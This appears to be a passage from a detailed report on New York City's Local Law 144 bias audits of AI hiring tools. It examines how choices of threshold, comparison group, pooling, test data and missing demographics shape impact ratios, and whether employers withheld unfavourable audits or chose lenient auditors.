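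A ratio above 1.0 means that the comparison group was not the most selected one, which also raises the other groups' ratios. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of one group, 50 percent of a second and 45 percent of a third. Under the law's formula, the third group's ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. Dividing by the second group's rate instead gives the third group 0.90 and the first group 1.2. DCI's reports explain that its method of combining data sometimes led to a comparison group other than the most selected one, so some of its reported ratios might have been lower under the law's formula.

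### The same results under different names

Some employers posted results that exactly matched those of other employers. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" because the reports contain no note that the figures appear elsewhere. To count as duplicates, two entries had to match on the tool, its type, the group's sex and race, and the number of applicants, and usually also on the impact ratio and the data's dates.

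One set of results by sex in Pfizer's 2023 audit of HireVue tools also appears in Burlington's audit of HireVue tools for interns and new graduates. A drug company and a clothing retailer are unlikely to have had exactly the same numbers of male and female applicants and the same results. The researchers think the reports of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all draw on some of the same analyses.

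Some reports also contained duplicate results. HireVue's tools sort applicants into tiers, and an audit may test more than one cut-off, such as the top tier against the rest and the top two tiers against the bottom one. In a Burlington audit for an allocation analyst job, the results for women of two or more races were the same at both cut-offs, while those for other groups changed.

All the duplicates were in DCI's audits, and all the reports concerned HireVue except one from Wells Fargo, which did not identify the vendor. The researchers could not always establish the cause of the duplication. LL 144 allows employers to share an audit, but a Pfizer applicant cannot tell from such a report how many of the people in it, if any, applied to Pfizer.

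Duplicates also affect the counts. Wright and colleagues included each distinct report once, so five of their 18 employers added nothing to the 386 ratios. Gerchick and colleagues treated each employer's version as a separate audit, so a shared analysis would count several times, whether or not it found a low ratio. It isn't clear whether this pushed the 53 percent up or down, but the 116 audits contain less independent evidence than 116 separate analyses would.

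### Employers did publish unfavourable results

These results show that employers publish unfavourable audits as well as favourable ones. Roughly half of the audits in the larger dataset had a ratio that a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite. The Cornell study, which had a much smaller sample from the first months of enforcement, found nine such ratios. Duplicates and the weight of HireVue's audits make the 53 percent figure imprecise, but the true share is still above zero.

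Employers could still have withheld some audits, including the worst ones. If 70 of every 100 audits had a low ratio and employers withheld half of those, they would have published 35 audits with a low ratio and 30 without one. The share of published audits with a low ratio would then be 54 percent, about what Gerchick and colleagues found.

Some of the low ratios may also be due to chance. Suppose a tool advances every group at a true rate of 50 percent, and one group has 40 applicants. The group's ratio falls below 0.8 if fewer than 16 of them advance, which would happen about 8 percent of the time. An audit with several small groups is more likely to find at least one such ratio. A ratio above 0.8 can also be misleading if demographic data are missing, the test data are artificial or small groups are left out.

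### How companies and the press described the results

LL 144 sets no pass mark, but many people have written about its audits as if it did. News coverage from 2023, quoted by the ACLU of Florida, described the law as making employers "prove their AI hiring software isn’t sexist or racist". The NYCLU, the ACLU's New York affiliate, objected that a tool "declared to be bias-free by an audit could nevertheless be discriminatory".

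Some vendors made equally broad claims. Gerchick and colleagues cite Sense, which announced that it had passed its bias audit and that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard for another vendor, Beamery, rated results green, yellow or red. Every result for its tool was green, meaning "clear", but the audit used only test data.

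One auditor, BABL AI, gave formal verdicts on whether a tool had "passed", even where demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues cite its audits of a matching tool made by Eightfold as examples. They found no published BABL AI audit with a failing verdict, but BABL AI accounts for only about seven of the 44 reports.

HackerRank (2024), which sells coding tests to employers, posted an audit of its system for detecting plagiarism. The auditor, BABL AI, gave a "PASS" overall and for the measurement of disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. These verdicts mostly concern how well HackerRank had tested and managed the system. A disparate impact ratio below 0.8 would not have meant a fail, as long as the company could justify the group's disadvantage. BABL AI also stated in the report that the audit did not certify the system as "bias-free",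 but a reader who sees a column of passes could easily miss this.

BABL AI's method may also explain why nobody has found a failing report. In the last stage, according to HackerRank's document, the auditor drafts the report and certifies the tool if the client passes. The document does not mention a report for a client that fails. Such a client may fix the problems and try again, or the audit may end there, so readers can infer little from the published passes about how many clients failed at first.

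A pass does not guarantee that the published figures are correct. HackerRank's table by race lists 1,070 Black applicants, but its combined table lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, with identical selection rates. The combined table also lists 1,621 Asian applicants, compared with 1,184 in the table by race. HackerRank may have introduced these errors when it copied the tables to its website, but job seekers see that version.

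Auditors also use the public record in their marketing. When BABL AI's reports appeared in the ACLU's list of published audits, the company announced on its website that the list had "shone a spotlight on the impactful work of BABL AI" (Werner, 2023, *BABL AI’s Bias Audits Spotlighted in ACLU Repository*). The list is crowd-sourced, so inclusion is not an endorsement.

Other companies claimed less. PwC published its rates and ratios without giving a verdict or claiming to be free of bias, but it reserved the right to argue that its tool is not an automated employment decision tool (AEDT).

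## How far can the choice of data and metric change the result?

An impact ratio depends on the tool, on which applicants the auditor counts, and on how the auditor compares them. The same scores can give women a ratio of 0.92 under the formula in New York City's LL 144 and 0.43 at the cut-off an employer uses. The city's rules set some of these choices and leave the rest to auditors and their clients.

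### Who chose the formula

While writing the rules, DCWP changed the formula for tools that score applicants. Its first proposal, in September 2022, required auditors to compare the groups' average scores, according to National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. After public comments, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) replaced the average with the median. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) kept the median. It also let auditors leave out the ratios of very small groups and required them to report how many applicants were of unknown race or sex.

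DCWP attributed the changes to issues raised in the comments, but did not name the commenters who had persuaded it. *Auditing Work* counts 46 comments in the last round, in January 2023, including 13 from civil society organisations, seven from developers of hiring systems, six from employment law firms and four from audit firms. The commenters disagreed mainly about which tools the law should cover and who could be an auditor. The research institute Data & Society, for example, criticised the definition of an AEDT and the restriction of audits to sex and race in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Some auditors did comment on the formula. The audit firm Holistic AI warned that certain patterns of scores could make it give misleading results, according to DCWP's page of comments, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

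Switching to the median made the test stricter. If men average 60 out of 100 and women average 50, the ratio of the averages is 0.83, which looks acceptable even though a ten-point gap could keep many women from an interview. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to everyone's score would raise it to 0.94 (150 ÷ 160) without changing anyone's rank. Comparing the shares above the median avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

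### The median and the employer's real cut-off

The median is the score that splits the applicants in half, but few employers advance half of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, who are 14 men and 6 women.

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Women's impact ratio |
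|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 52 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 0.92 |
| Top 20 applicants | 14 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.43 |

The audit would report 0.92. With so few people advancing, luck alone would produce a gap of 14 to 6 or wider about one time in ten, so this employer's figures would not prove much. If ten times as many people had applied and advanced in the same proportions, luck would not be a plausible explanation, and the audit would still report 0.92.

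These numbers are deliberately extreme, but ordinary scores can produce a milder version of the problem. In the next table, men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher, which most psychologists would call a small difference.

| Share of all applicants who advance | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women's impact ratio |
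|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.8% | 77.2% | 0.93 |
| 50% (the median) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 22.8% | 17.2% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |

An audit that set the cut-off at the median score would report no ratio below 0.8, while an employer that advanced only the top fifth of applicants would have one. Many employers are more selective than that by the end of the process. In a comment published on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 for each. A tool that screens applicants early may advance a larger share than this, but probably not as much as half.

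Part of the fall in the ratio comes from arithmetic. Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out in a comment to DCWP that the four-fifths rule is easier to break when few people advance. Rates of 1.5 and 2 percent break the rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while rates of 76 and 95 percent meet it with a gap of 19 points. A low ratio at a strict cut-off can therefore affect fewer people than a higher ratio at a loose one.

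The problem does not arise when the tool itself selects applicants, because the auditor then uses the real selection rates. The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor of a scoring tool could also add the ratio at the employer's own cut-off.

### A test on real scores

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argued that neither the average nor the median can reliably detect bias, because each reduces a whole range of scores to one number. All four authors worked for Holistic AI, an audit firm that might gain from a more elaborate test that clients need help with. But they were also criticising a test that their employer would have to sell, and readers can check most of their arguments with simple arithmetic.

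In one constructed example, two groups both average 50 points, but one group's scores are more spread out. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio is 1.0 whether the threshold is the average or the median. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14 points, however, about 5 percent of the narrower group and 24 percent of the wider group score above 60, so an employer with a cut-off of 60 would have a ratio of 0.20.

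They then used data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those who scored at least 50. Testing each model by sex and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, switching between the median and the company's cut-off moved at least one group's impact ratio across 0.8.

| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
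|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

Using the median hid a low ratio in three cases and produced one in the fourth that did not exist at the real cut-off. The effect on an audit would have been a little smaller, because model 3 had a ratio of about 0.7 for Black candidates by either method, so its audit would have contained a low ratio anyway. Only models 1 and 5 would have had no low ratio for any ethnic group at the median but a low ratio at the real cut-off, and model 1's was only just below 0.8.

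This is evidence that the median can hide a disparity, but it comes from one company whose cut-off was in the middle of the scale. Filippi and colleagues had not expected the two methods to differ much at such a cut-off. Employers with stricter cut-offs could see larger differences, in either direction.

The average did worse than the median. In these four comparisons, no ratio of average scores was below 0.8, even for the Black candidates in model 3, whose ratio was 0.84 by the average and 0.70 at the cut-off. Filippi and colleagues proposed two replacements: the average ratio across all possible cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the mixed-ethnicity group in model 3, these were 0.83 and 65 percent, so only the second would have raised a warning. They accepted that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should use it.

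### Which group to compare with

LL 144 compares each group's rate with that of the highest-rated group. No other comparison group can give a lower ratio, so this part of the formula is as strict as possible. DCWP's hypothetical "culture fit" audit, in which 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, shows how much the choice of comparison group matters.

| Compared with | Their scoring rate | Asian women's ratio |
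|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men, the highest-rated large group | 75% | 0.33 |
| All applicants | 50% | 0.50 |
| White men | 35% | 0.71 |

An auditor who departs from the rule can therefore only raise the ratios or leave them unchanged. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1.0, a sign of such departures, in 54 percent of audits. Most of these ratios came from DCI's way of combining data, but an audit posted by ZoomInfo seems to have used the highest rate among groups making up more than 2 percent of the data.

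There is a sensible reason for ZoomInfo's version. Suppose a tool advances half of every group in the long run, but one group has only ten applicants and seven of them happen to advance. Every group with a 50 percent rate then has a ratio of 0.71, because two extra people advanced by chance. An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* had a similar objection to the law's formula. In a traditional analysis, the analyst decides which group to protect before looking at the data, whereas under LL 144 the data determine the comparison group. The auditor thought this ruined the test's statistical validity and made cherry-picking easier. On its own, though, comparing every group with the one that has the highest rate tends to make a tool look worse than it is.

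### Groups under 2 percent of the data

DCWP added the exclusion for small groups to the final rule after the second round of comments, and it had good statistical reasons. Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, an audit firm, had told DCWP that splitting applicants by both race and sex could leave so few people in a category that the results were misleading, and that publishing them could imply discrimination without real evidence of it.

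In DCWP's example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected eight, their ratio would have been 0.90. Four of the 23 ratios in the example concern groups small enough to leave out.

The exclusion is based on a group's share of the applicants, even though the reliability of its ratio depends on the number of people in it. In the culture-fit example, a group of four makes up 2.4 percent of the 168 applicants, so a small employer like this has to publish a ratio that is nearly meaningless. At a large employer with 65,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,200, which is enough people for a fairly precise ratio.

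A reader can still calculate an omitted ratio, but any count of ratios will leave it out. Gerchick and colleagues found that the exclusion most often affected Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and Native American or Alaska Native applicants.

### Combining jobs and employers

An auditor may pool records from different jobs and different employers. O'Sullivan warned that a tool could be fair for nursing jobs and discriminate in engineering, yet still satisfy the four-fifths rule when the results are combined. The invented figures below show how.

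| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Engineering | 200 of 400 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50, for women |
| Both jobs pooled | 260 of 500 (52%) | 265 of 500 (53%) | 0.98, for men |

Women who apply for the engineering job are half as likely to advance as men, but the pooled audit has ratios close to 1. The disparity disappears because most of the women applied for the job in which more people advance. Pooling can also create a disparity that no single job has, if a tool treats men and women alike in every job but more women apply for the jobs with strict cut-offs.

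Pooling several employers' data adds another problem, because employers that lease the same tool may set different cut-offs. An employer that supplies 500 of the 100,000 records in a pool has almost no effect on the result, however it treats its own applicants. An employer that has never used the tool need not supply any records. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it, and could not identify the job in 62 percent of audits.

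Some employers still have a reason to pool data. A small employer may need other firms' records to have enough data for a meaningful result, and a new customer has no records of its own. But the rules also allow pooling in other cases. In one example in DCWP's final rule, an employer with three years of sufficient data may rely either on its own records or on a pool to which it has contributed them. The data rules do not prevent it from calculating both results and publishing the better one.

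### Test data and random scores

Gerchick and colleagues found that 75 percent of the 44 reports used historical data and 16 percent used test data. They could not identify the type in the remaining 9 percent. DCWP's rules define test data only as data that is not historical, and do not require it to resemble the job's applicants.

In at least one audit, a Python function generated the applicants' scores at random, so the scores differed between groups only by luck. With 1,000 invented applicants in each group, about half of every group will score above the median, and every ratio will almost certainly be above 0.8, even if the real tool rejects every woman who applies.

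DCWP's rules probably do not allow an auditor to use random scores. They define a scoring rate using scores that an AEDT has calculated, and a random number generator is not the employer's AEDT. Whoever chose the method may have misunderstood the purpose of the exercise or wanted an easy way to fill in the table, but the audit does not show which.

Another audit, of HackerRank's image analysis tool, used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues left that tool out of their analysis of impact ratios because applicants do not want to be selected by it, so the audit did not affect the share of audits with a low ratio.

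### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Missing demographic information affects far more audits than the use of test data does. In 83 percent of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several of these, more applicants had missing information than complete information.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the people left out could make. For each group, they asked what would happen if every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to that group, and the tool had advanced either none of them or all of them:

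lowest possible rate = group members selected ÷ (group members who applied + unknown applicants)

highest possible rate = (group members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (group members who applied + unknown applicants)

They then divided both rates by the published rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool advances 90 of a group's 200 applicants, the most selected group's rate is 50 percent, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown.

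| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the rules require | 90 ÷ 200 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All belong to the group and none advanced | 90 ÷ 250 = 36% | 0.72 |
| All belong to the group and all advanced | 140 ÷ 250 = 56% | 1.12 |
| Ten belong to the group and none of the ten advanced | 90 ÷ 210 = 43% | 0.86 |

When all the applicants of unknown race or sex were assigned to one group, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that these applicants have the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. The share that could have been below 0.8 then fell to 28 percent. The last row of the table applies this assumption to a group that makes up a fifth of the known applicants.

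Neither figure estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Both include ratios already below 0.8, and both assume the worst about whom the tool rejected. The 70 percent also adds up scenarios that cannot all be true together, because the same 50 people cannot belong to every group at once. However, Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect demographic data and concluded that the milder assumption was unlikely to hold in practice. The safest reading is that missing data leave many of the favourable ratios uncertain, and that the true ratios could be higher or lower.

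Auditors could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many of the unknown applicants advanced, though LL 144 does not require them to. If 25 of the 50 in the example had advanced, the worst case for the group would be that the 25 who did not advance all belonged to it. Its rate would then be 90 ÷ 225, or 40 percent, and its ratio would be 0.80 instead of 0.72.

Employers may lack the information for ordinary reasons. Applicants may decline to give it, and O'Sullivan told DCWP that many vendors avoid collecting it because of privacy laws. Some auditors guess race or sex from names, according to interviewees in *Auditing Work*, although the rules forbid it. One auditor described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women because women are half of the US population.

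Guessing which group each applicant belongs to tends to make the groups' results look more alike. Suppose a tool advances 50 percent of one group and 35 percent of another of the same size, a ratio of 0.70. If the auditor misclassifies a random fifth of each group, the rates become 47 and 38 percent and the ratio rises to 0.81. The tool then passes the common four-fifths (0.80) threshold it would otherwise have failed, even if the auditor guessed in good faith.

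### Picking the best result

An auditor could get a good result without any of these technical methods, by choosing which data to include. *Auditing Work* quotes an auditor who said that DCWP's guidance had almost nothing about how to sample data, and that in bad faith "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". That auditor and others denied ever doing so.

An employer could get a favorable result just by choosing which period to audit. Suppose a tool advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women in the long run, and 100 men and 100 women apply each quarter. The true ratio is 0.70, but the observed ratio will be 0.8 or more by chance in about one quarter out of five. An employer that looked at four quarters and submitted the best one would have about a 60 percent chance of reporting a ratio of at least 0.8, and every number in the audit would be accurate.

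Employers and auditors vary in the periods they draw data from. Gerchick and colleagues compared 2023 and 2024 audits of the same tools and found that some of the later audits seemed to reuse data from the earlier period, while others used newer data or a mixture of the two. LL 144 limits the age of an audit to one year but sets no limit on the age of its data. None of this shows that anyone compared several periods and kept the most favorable one.

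In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) describe a related problem in algorithm development. They define discrimination-hacking as selecting a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, when it may not be fair to people outside that sample. A developer can do this deliberately, or by accident after testing many models and trusting the best result.

They demonstrated it with mortgage data from the Boston area. They trained four common types of model to make lending predictions with as small a gap as possible between men and women, then measured the gap on data they had held back. They repeated this ten times, dividing the data randomly each time. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions.

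| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the division that most favoured logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was on average the least fair of the four methods, by a factor of about two. A developer who reported only the most favourable division of the data could present it as the fairest. On a German credit dataset, its gap averaged 9.2 points but was only 0.8 on the most favourable division.

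In another experiment, they trained and tested the models on one population and then applied them to a different one. When they applied the mortgage models from the county that contains Boston to a more rural area nearby, the gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. They also applied models trained on California census data on income to Tennessee. The fairest model in California had a gap of 3.3 points there and 11.5 in Tennessee, where it was no longer the fairest of the four.

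These experiments show that the method works, but they don't show that companies use it. Black and colleagues deliberately looked for misleading cases, and none of their data came from hiring. LL 144's requirement to use historical data provides some protection, because a vendor cannot choose a model based on its results for people who have not yet applied. That protection is weaker when the auditor uses test data, or old records that the vendor has already used to compare models.

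The fixed formula prevents another kind of manipulation. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes companies that publish the fairness measures their system passes and suppress those it fails. An employer in New York can add a more flattering measure to its audit, but it must still publish the impact ratios.

### What the rules allow and what people did on purpose

The rules require much of what makes the audits unreliable. An employer that reports scoring rates at the median and leaves out applicants of unknown race is following DCWP's instructions, even if it knows that both practices help it. Employers can choose whether to pool data, use test data or omit small groups, and many can meet the conditions the rules set for doing so.

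Using the wrong comparison group, replacing the tool's scores with random numbers and guessing applicants' race appear to break the rules, but there is no evidence that anyone did these things to conceal a disparity. DCI explained in its reports how it combined data, which would be odd if it aimed to deceive. The published summaries contain only the final figures, so an investigator trying to show intent would need drafts, emails or working files in which someone had calculated a worse result and set it aside.

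The interviews in *Auditing Work* hint at how bad results might disappear without anyone planning to hide them. One auditor described clients who shared little data at first and gave full access once early results indicated a problem. Another recalled that clients first reacted to bad figures by saying they must have supplied the wrong data. They may have been right, and fuller data can improve an audit. But clients who look for mistakes only after an unfavourable result will correct errors that make their tools look biased and miss errors that make them look fair.

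## Did employers hide bad audits or shop for lenient auditors?

Auditors say some employers paid for audits and did not post them. Many employers decided that the law did not cover them, and at least one stopped using its tools for New York jobs. But there is no documented case of audit shopping in the strict sense, where a client looks for the auditor most likely to report a good result. The evidence is too limited to show how common any of these practices is.

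### What auditors said about their clients

The testimony comes from interviews for *Auditing Work*. The researchers found auditors through published audits, their own contacts and recommendations from other interviewees. They sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 people between July 2023 and January 2024, though the preprint gives the number as 16. Three pairs were colleagues, so the 17 came from 14 organisations. Eleven worked for firms that did audits under LL 144. The others prepared companies for audits, certified other firms' audits, or worked on hiring technology in other ways.

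Some auditors with published audits did not accept the invitation to be interviewed. An auditor that skewed results in its clients' favor would have had good reason not to take part, so the interviews probably reveal more about careful auditors than careless ones.

The published paper contains almost nothing about withheld audits. *Null Compliance*, which shares two of its authors, reports that several auditors told interviewers about clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered but declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues do not say how many auditors or audits this involved, who the clients were, or what the audits found.

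The testimony shows that employers withheld audits, but without the results it cannot show whether they were more likely to withhold bad ones. A cautious lawyer might advise a client not to publish any figures, because a ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer from a lawsuit. If employers withheld good and bad audits at the same rate, the public would see fewer audits, but the share with low ratios would stay about the same. Some clients may also have disagreed with their auditors about whether the law applied, and auditors earn more when it does.

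The interviewees also said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues contrast this with the very small share of low ratios in the audits they collected, and suspect that employers were more likely to publish good results. The contrast is much weaker when counting audits instead of ratios, because Gerchick and colleagues found at least one low ratio in 53 percent of published audits. If the auditors meant that a tool breaks the rule when any group's ratio is below 0.8, the public record is close to what they described. They may have meant something stricter, but neither paper gives a stricter definition.

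### A published audit that disappeared

Wright and colleagues identified one employer that may have withdrawn an audit because of its results. The employer took the report offline before their search began in late October 2023, but other researchers had saved a copy. It showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply to Wright and colleagues.

They suggest that the employer may have stopped using such tools in New York. That would explain the removal but might not make it lawful, because an employer must keep the summary online for six months after it last uses the tool. Enforcement had begun less than four months before the October search, so an employer that had used the tool at any time since then should still have had its summary online. But this employer may have stopped using the tool before enforcement began, or decided that the law never applied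 to it.

An employer that wants to hide a bad audit would normally never post it, which leaves no trace. We can therefore infer little from one withdrawal about how many audits employers withheld from the start.

Other audits have disappeared too. *Auditing Work* notes that some of the 19 audits from the first search in 2023 were no longer online, but does not describe their results. Employers often overwrite old audits, so a missing report is not suspicious in itself.

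Anyone could run a better test with the public dataset from Gerchick and colleagues. If employers stopped publishing because of bad results, the 12 reports from 2023 with no counterpart for 2024 should contain lower ratios than the 13 that had one. With only 25 reports, though, a moderate difference could easily be due to chance. The same pattern would appear if employers dropped tools that had done badly, as the law's supporters hoped they would.

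### Why withholding an audit could pay

An employer with a bad result has to weigh the fine for withholding it against the risk that a published ratio will support a discrimination case. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. The EEOC would not normally see an employer's selection rates unless someone complained. Wright and colleagues note that no federal agency has promised not to hold an audit against an employer that published it to comply with a local law (a "safe harbour").

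The choice depends on how large and how likely each cost is. Suppose that posting a low ratio raises the chance of a $2 million lawsuit by one percentage point. Posting then costs $20,000 on average. Withholding the audit for a year is cheaper unless the chance of the maximum fine, $547,500, is above about 3.7 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a large fine may not deter an employer that does not expect to pay it.

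Employers had little reason to expect a fine in the law's first years. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that the city had brought no enforcement actions, and state auditors later found only a few. One interviewee in *Auditing Work* thought job seekers would find it impossible to prove a complaint.

The risk of a costly lawsuit is uncertain too. Wright and colleagues argue that discrimination cases can cost much more than the city's fines, and cite the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias. But in that settlement iTutorGroup paid $365,000, less than the theoretical maximum fine. Its software automatically screened out older applicants, and LL 144 audits do not cover age, so the case is a poor guide to what a low ratio for women or Black applicants might cost. A lawsuit on behalf of thousands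 of applicants could cost far more than that settlement.

WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement. If that makes a fine seem likely, some employers will post audits they would have withheld. Others may put more effort into arguing that the law does not cover them.

The law places no duty on vendors, so a vendor can pay for an audit, advertise a good result and legally keep a bad one private. Their main incentive to publish, unlike that of employers, is good publicity, so one would expect selective publication to be more common among vendors than among employers.

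### How much withholding could distort the record

Suppose that auditors complete 100 audits and half of them contain a ratio below 0.8. If clients post 60 percent of the good audits and 10 percent of the bad ones, only 5 of the 35 posted audits, or about 14 percent, would contain a ratio below 0.8.

| Result | Audits completed | Posted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratio below 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
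| At least one ratio below 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 65 |

The public sees 35 audits, and 30 of them (86 percent) look good, although only half of all the audits were good.

The distortion depends on how much more often clients post good audits than bad ones, not on how few they post overall. In the example, they post good audits six times as often. If they posted 12 percent of the good ones and 2 percent of the bad ones, the public would see only seven audits, but 86 percent of them would still look good.

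In this example, only 14 percent of the posted audits contain a low ratio, compared with the 53 percent that Gerchick and colleagues found among real posted audits. One can work backwards from the 53 percent to calculate what share of all completed audits would have to be bad under different amounts of selection.

| How much more often clients post good audits | Share of all audits with a low ratio |
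|---|---|
| Equally often | 53% |
| Twice as often | 69% |
| Three times as often | 77% |
| Six times as often | 87% |

If selection were as strong as in the example, nearly nine out of ten completed audits would have to contain a low ratio. That is possible because an audit may include more than 20 ratios, but the interviewees' estimate of "many, if not the majority" fits the first two rows better. The available evidence therefore fits mild selection, or none, better than it fits employers hiding almost every bad result.

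This is only a rough guide, because a few employers strongly affect the 53 percent figure and the auditors relied on experience rather than a count.

### Staying outside the law

Employers that consider themselves exempt from the law probably account for more of the missing audits than employers that withhold them. *Auditing Work* concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of an AEDT so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Most of the employers that answered Consumer Reports' emails also said that the law did not apply to them, although those that replied may not be typical.

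Employers can easily conclude that the law does not cover them. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote *Null Compliance* and *Auditing Work*, said that they had "almost unlimited discretion", according to NYSSCPA (2024). The employment law firm Fisher Phillips writes that employers "can properly note that they are not covered" as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. It also describes proposed state laws that would close this loophole and let applicants sue vendors as well as employers.

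Following that advice is legal if managers actually make the decisions. It may also serve one purpose of the law, since applicants then depend less on an unaudited score. But it is evasion if the employer changes only how it describes its process and recruiters still accept whatever the software recommends.

Hiring records could help distinguish the two. If an employer's recruiters advance 98 of every 100 applicants the software recommends and almost none of the others, its claim that people make the decisions is hard to believe. Even then, the recruiters and the software might be responding to the same qualifications. An investigator could check whether recruiters made similar choices before they could see the scores.

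One company told Consumer Reports that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service found that the law had led some employers to avoid them altogether. These employers may have expected bad results, but the cost of a yearly audit or uncertainty about a new law would also be reason enough. The company that kept its tools for jobs elsewhere broke no rule, since the city cannot regulate those jobs, but applicants there may still be screened by software that no independent auditor has examined.

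In most of these cases the employer presumably decided before anyone had calculated an impact ratio, so it was not hiding a result. But an employer could first calculate the ratio privately with only a spreadsheet, and *Auditing Work* notes that federal regulations already require employers to keep anonymised demographic records of their hiring. An employer that found a low ratio could then give the tool less weight and never commission an official audit. Nobody has shown that this happened, and without access to the employer's files, an outsider could not distinguish it from an honest decision that the law did not apply.

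### Did anyone shop for an auditor?

The rules let clients talk to several auditors and hire whichever they like, so audit shopping was possible. Gerchick and colleagues say future rules should prevent "opinion shopping" but treat it as outside the scope of their study. *Auditing Work* does not report any client asking auditors what result to expect. One interviewee said the first hurdle was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources, which suggests that some were more concerned about whether to pay for an audit at all than about who would do it.

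The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Three auditors produced more than half of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 percent, and BABL AI produced 16 percent. Business could be concentrated this way because clients chose lenient auditors, or because these firms started early, had good reputations or worked closely with a large vendor.

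JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all used HireVue's tools and posted audits by DCI. Four unrelated companies are unlikely to have chosen the same auditor independently, so HireVue probably had some part in the choice. Clients also had few alternatives. At the time of the interviews, the management consultancies that were auditing AI systems under other laws did not offer LL 144 audits. Finally, the researchers' search favoured auditors that display their work online, which would make the market look more concentrated than it was.

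Connecting concentration with leniency requires knowing whether the popular auditors report better results for similar tools. The dataset contains one promising case. BABL AI audited Eightfold's matching tool in 2023 and 2024, and BLDS audited Morgan Stanley's use of the same tool in both years. A difference between their results could come from the auditors' methods or from the applicants, because people who apply to an investment bank are not a typical sample of those whom Eightfold's software assesses.

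### Auditors' ties to their clients

Many interviewees in *Auditing Work* had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Under DCWP's rules, past work for a client does not by itself disqualify an auditor. Two interviewees worried that being paid for the audit could make it hard to stay independent. Two also pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting, prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. LL 144 has no equivalent rule.

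At least four interviewees from firms that carried out audits also offered clients guidance on reducing bias, and others sold legal advice or help with data management. Two interviewees said this kind of work paid better than the audit, which might take place only once a year. But their company prepared clients for audits and refused to call itself an auditor, partly because it thought an independent auditor should not give advice.

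An auditor that also sells help with reducing bias has a reason not to upset its client if it hopes for a larger contract, but it also gains from finding some bias to reduce. The interviews do not show which incentive was stronger.

Working closely with clients can also improve an audit. One auditor said it had to help clients manage their data better before it could audit them properly. An auditor without such close ties might have had to work with incomplete records. But those ties can weaken the auditor's independence.

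Some employers had their own staff do early audits, reasoning that another department would count as independent. These audits would not meet DCWP's rules on independence. The paper does not say how many there were or whether the employers published them. The conflict of interest is more obvious here than in any of the other arrangements, but this is not audit shopping, because these employers did not choose among outside auditors.

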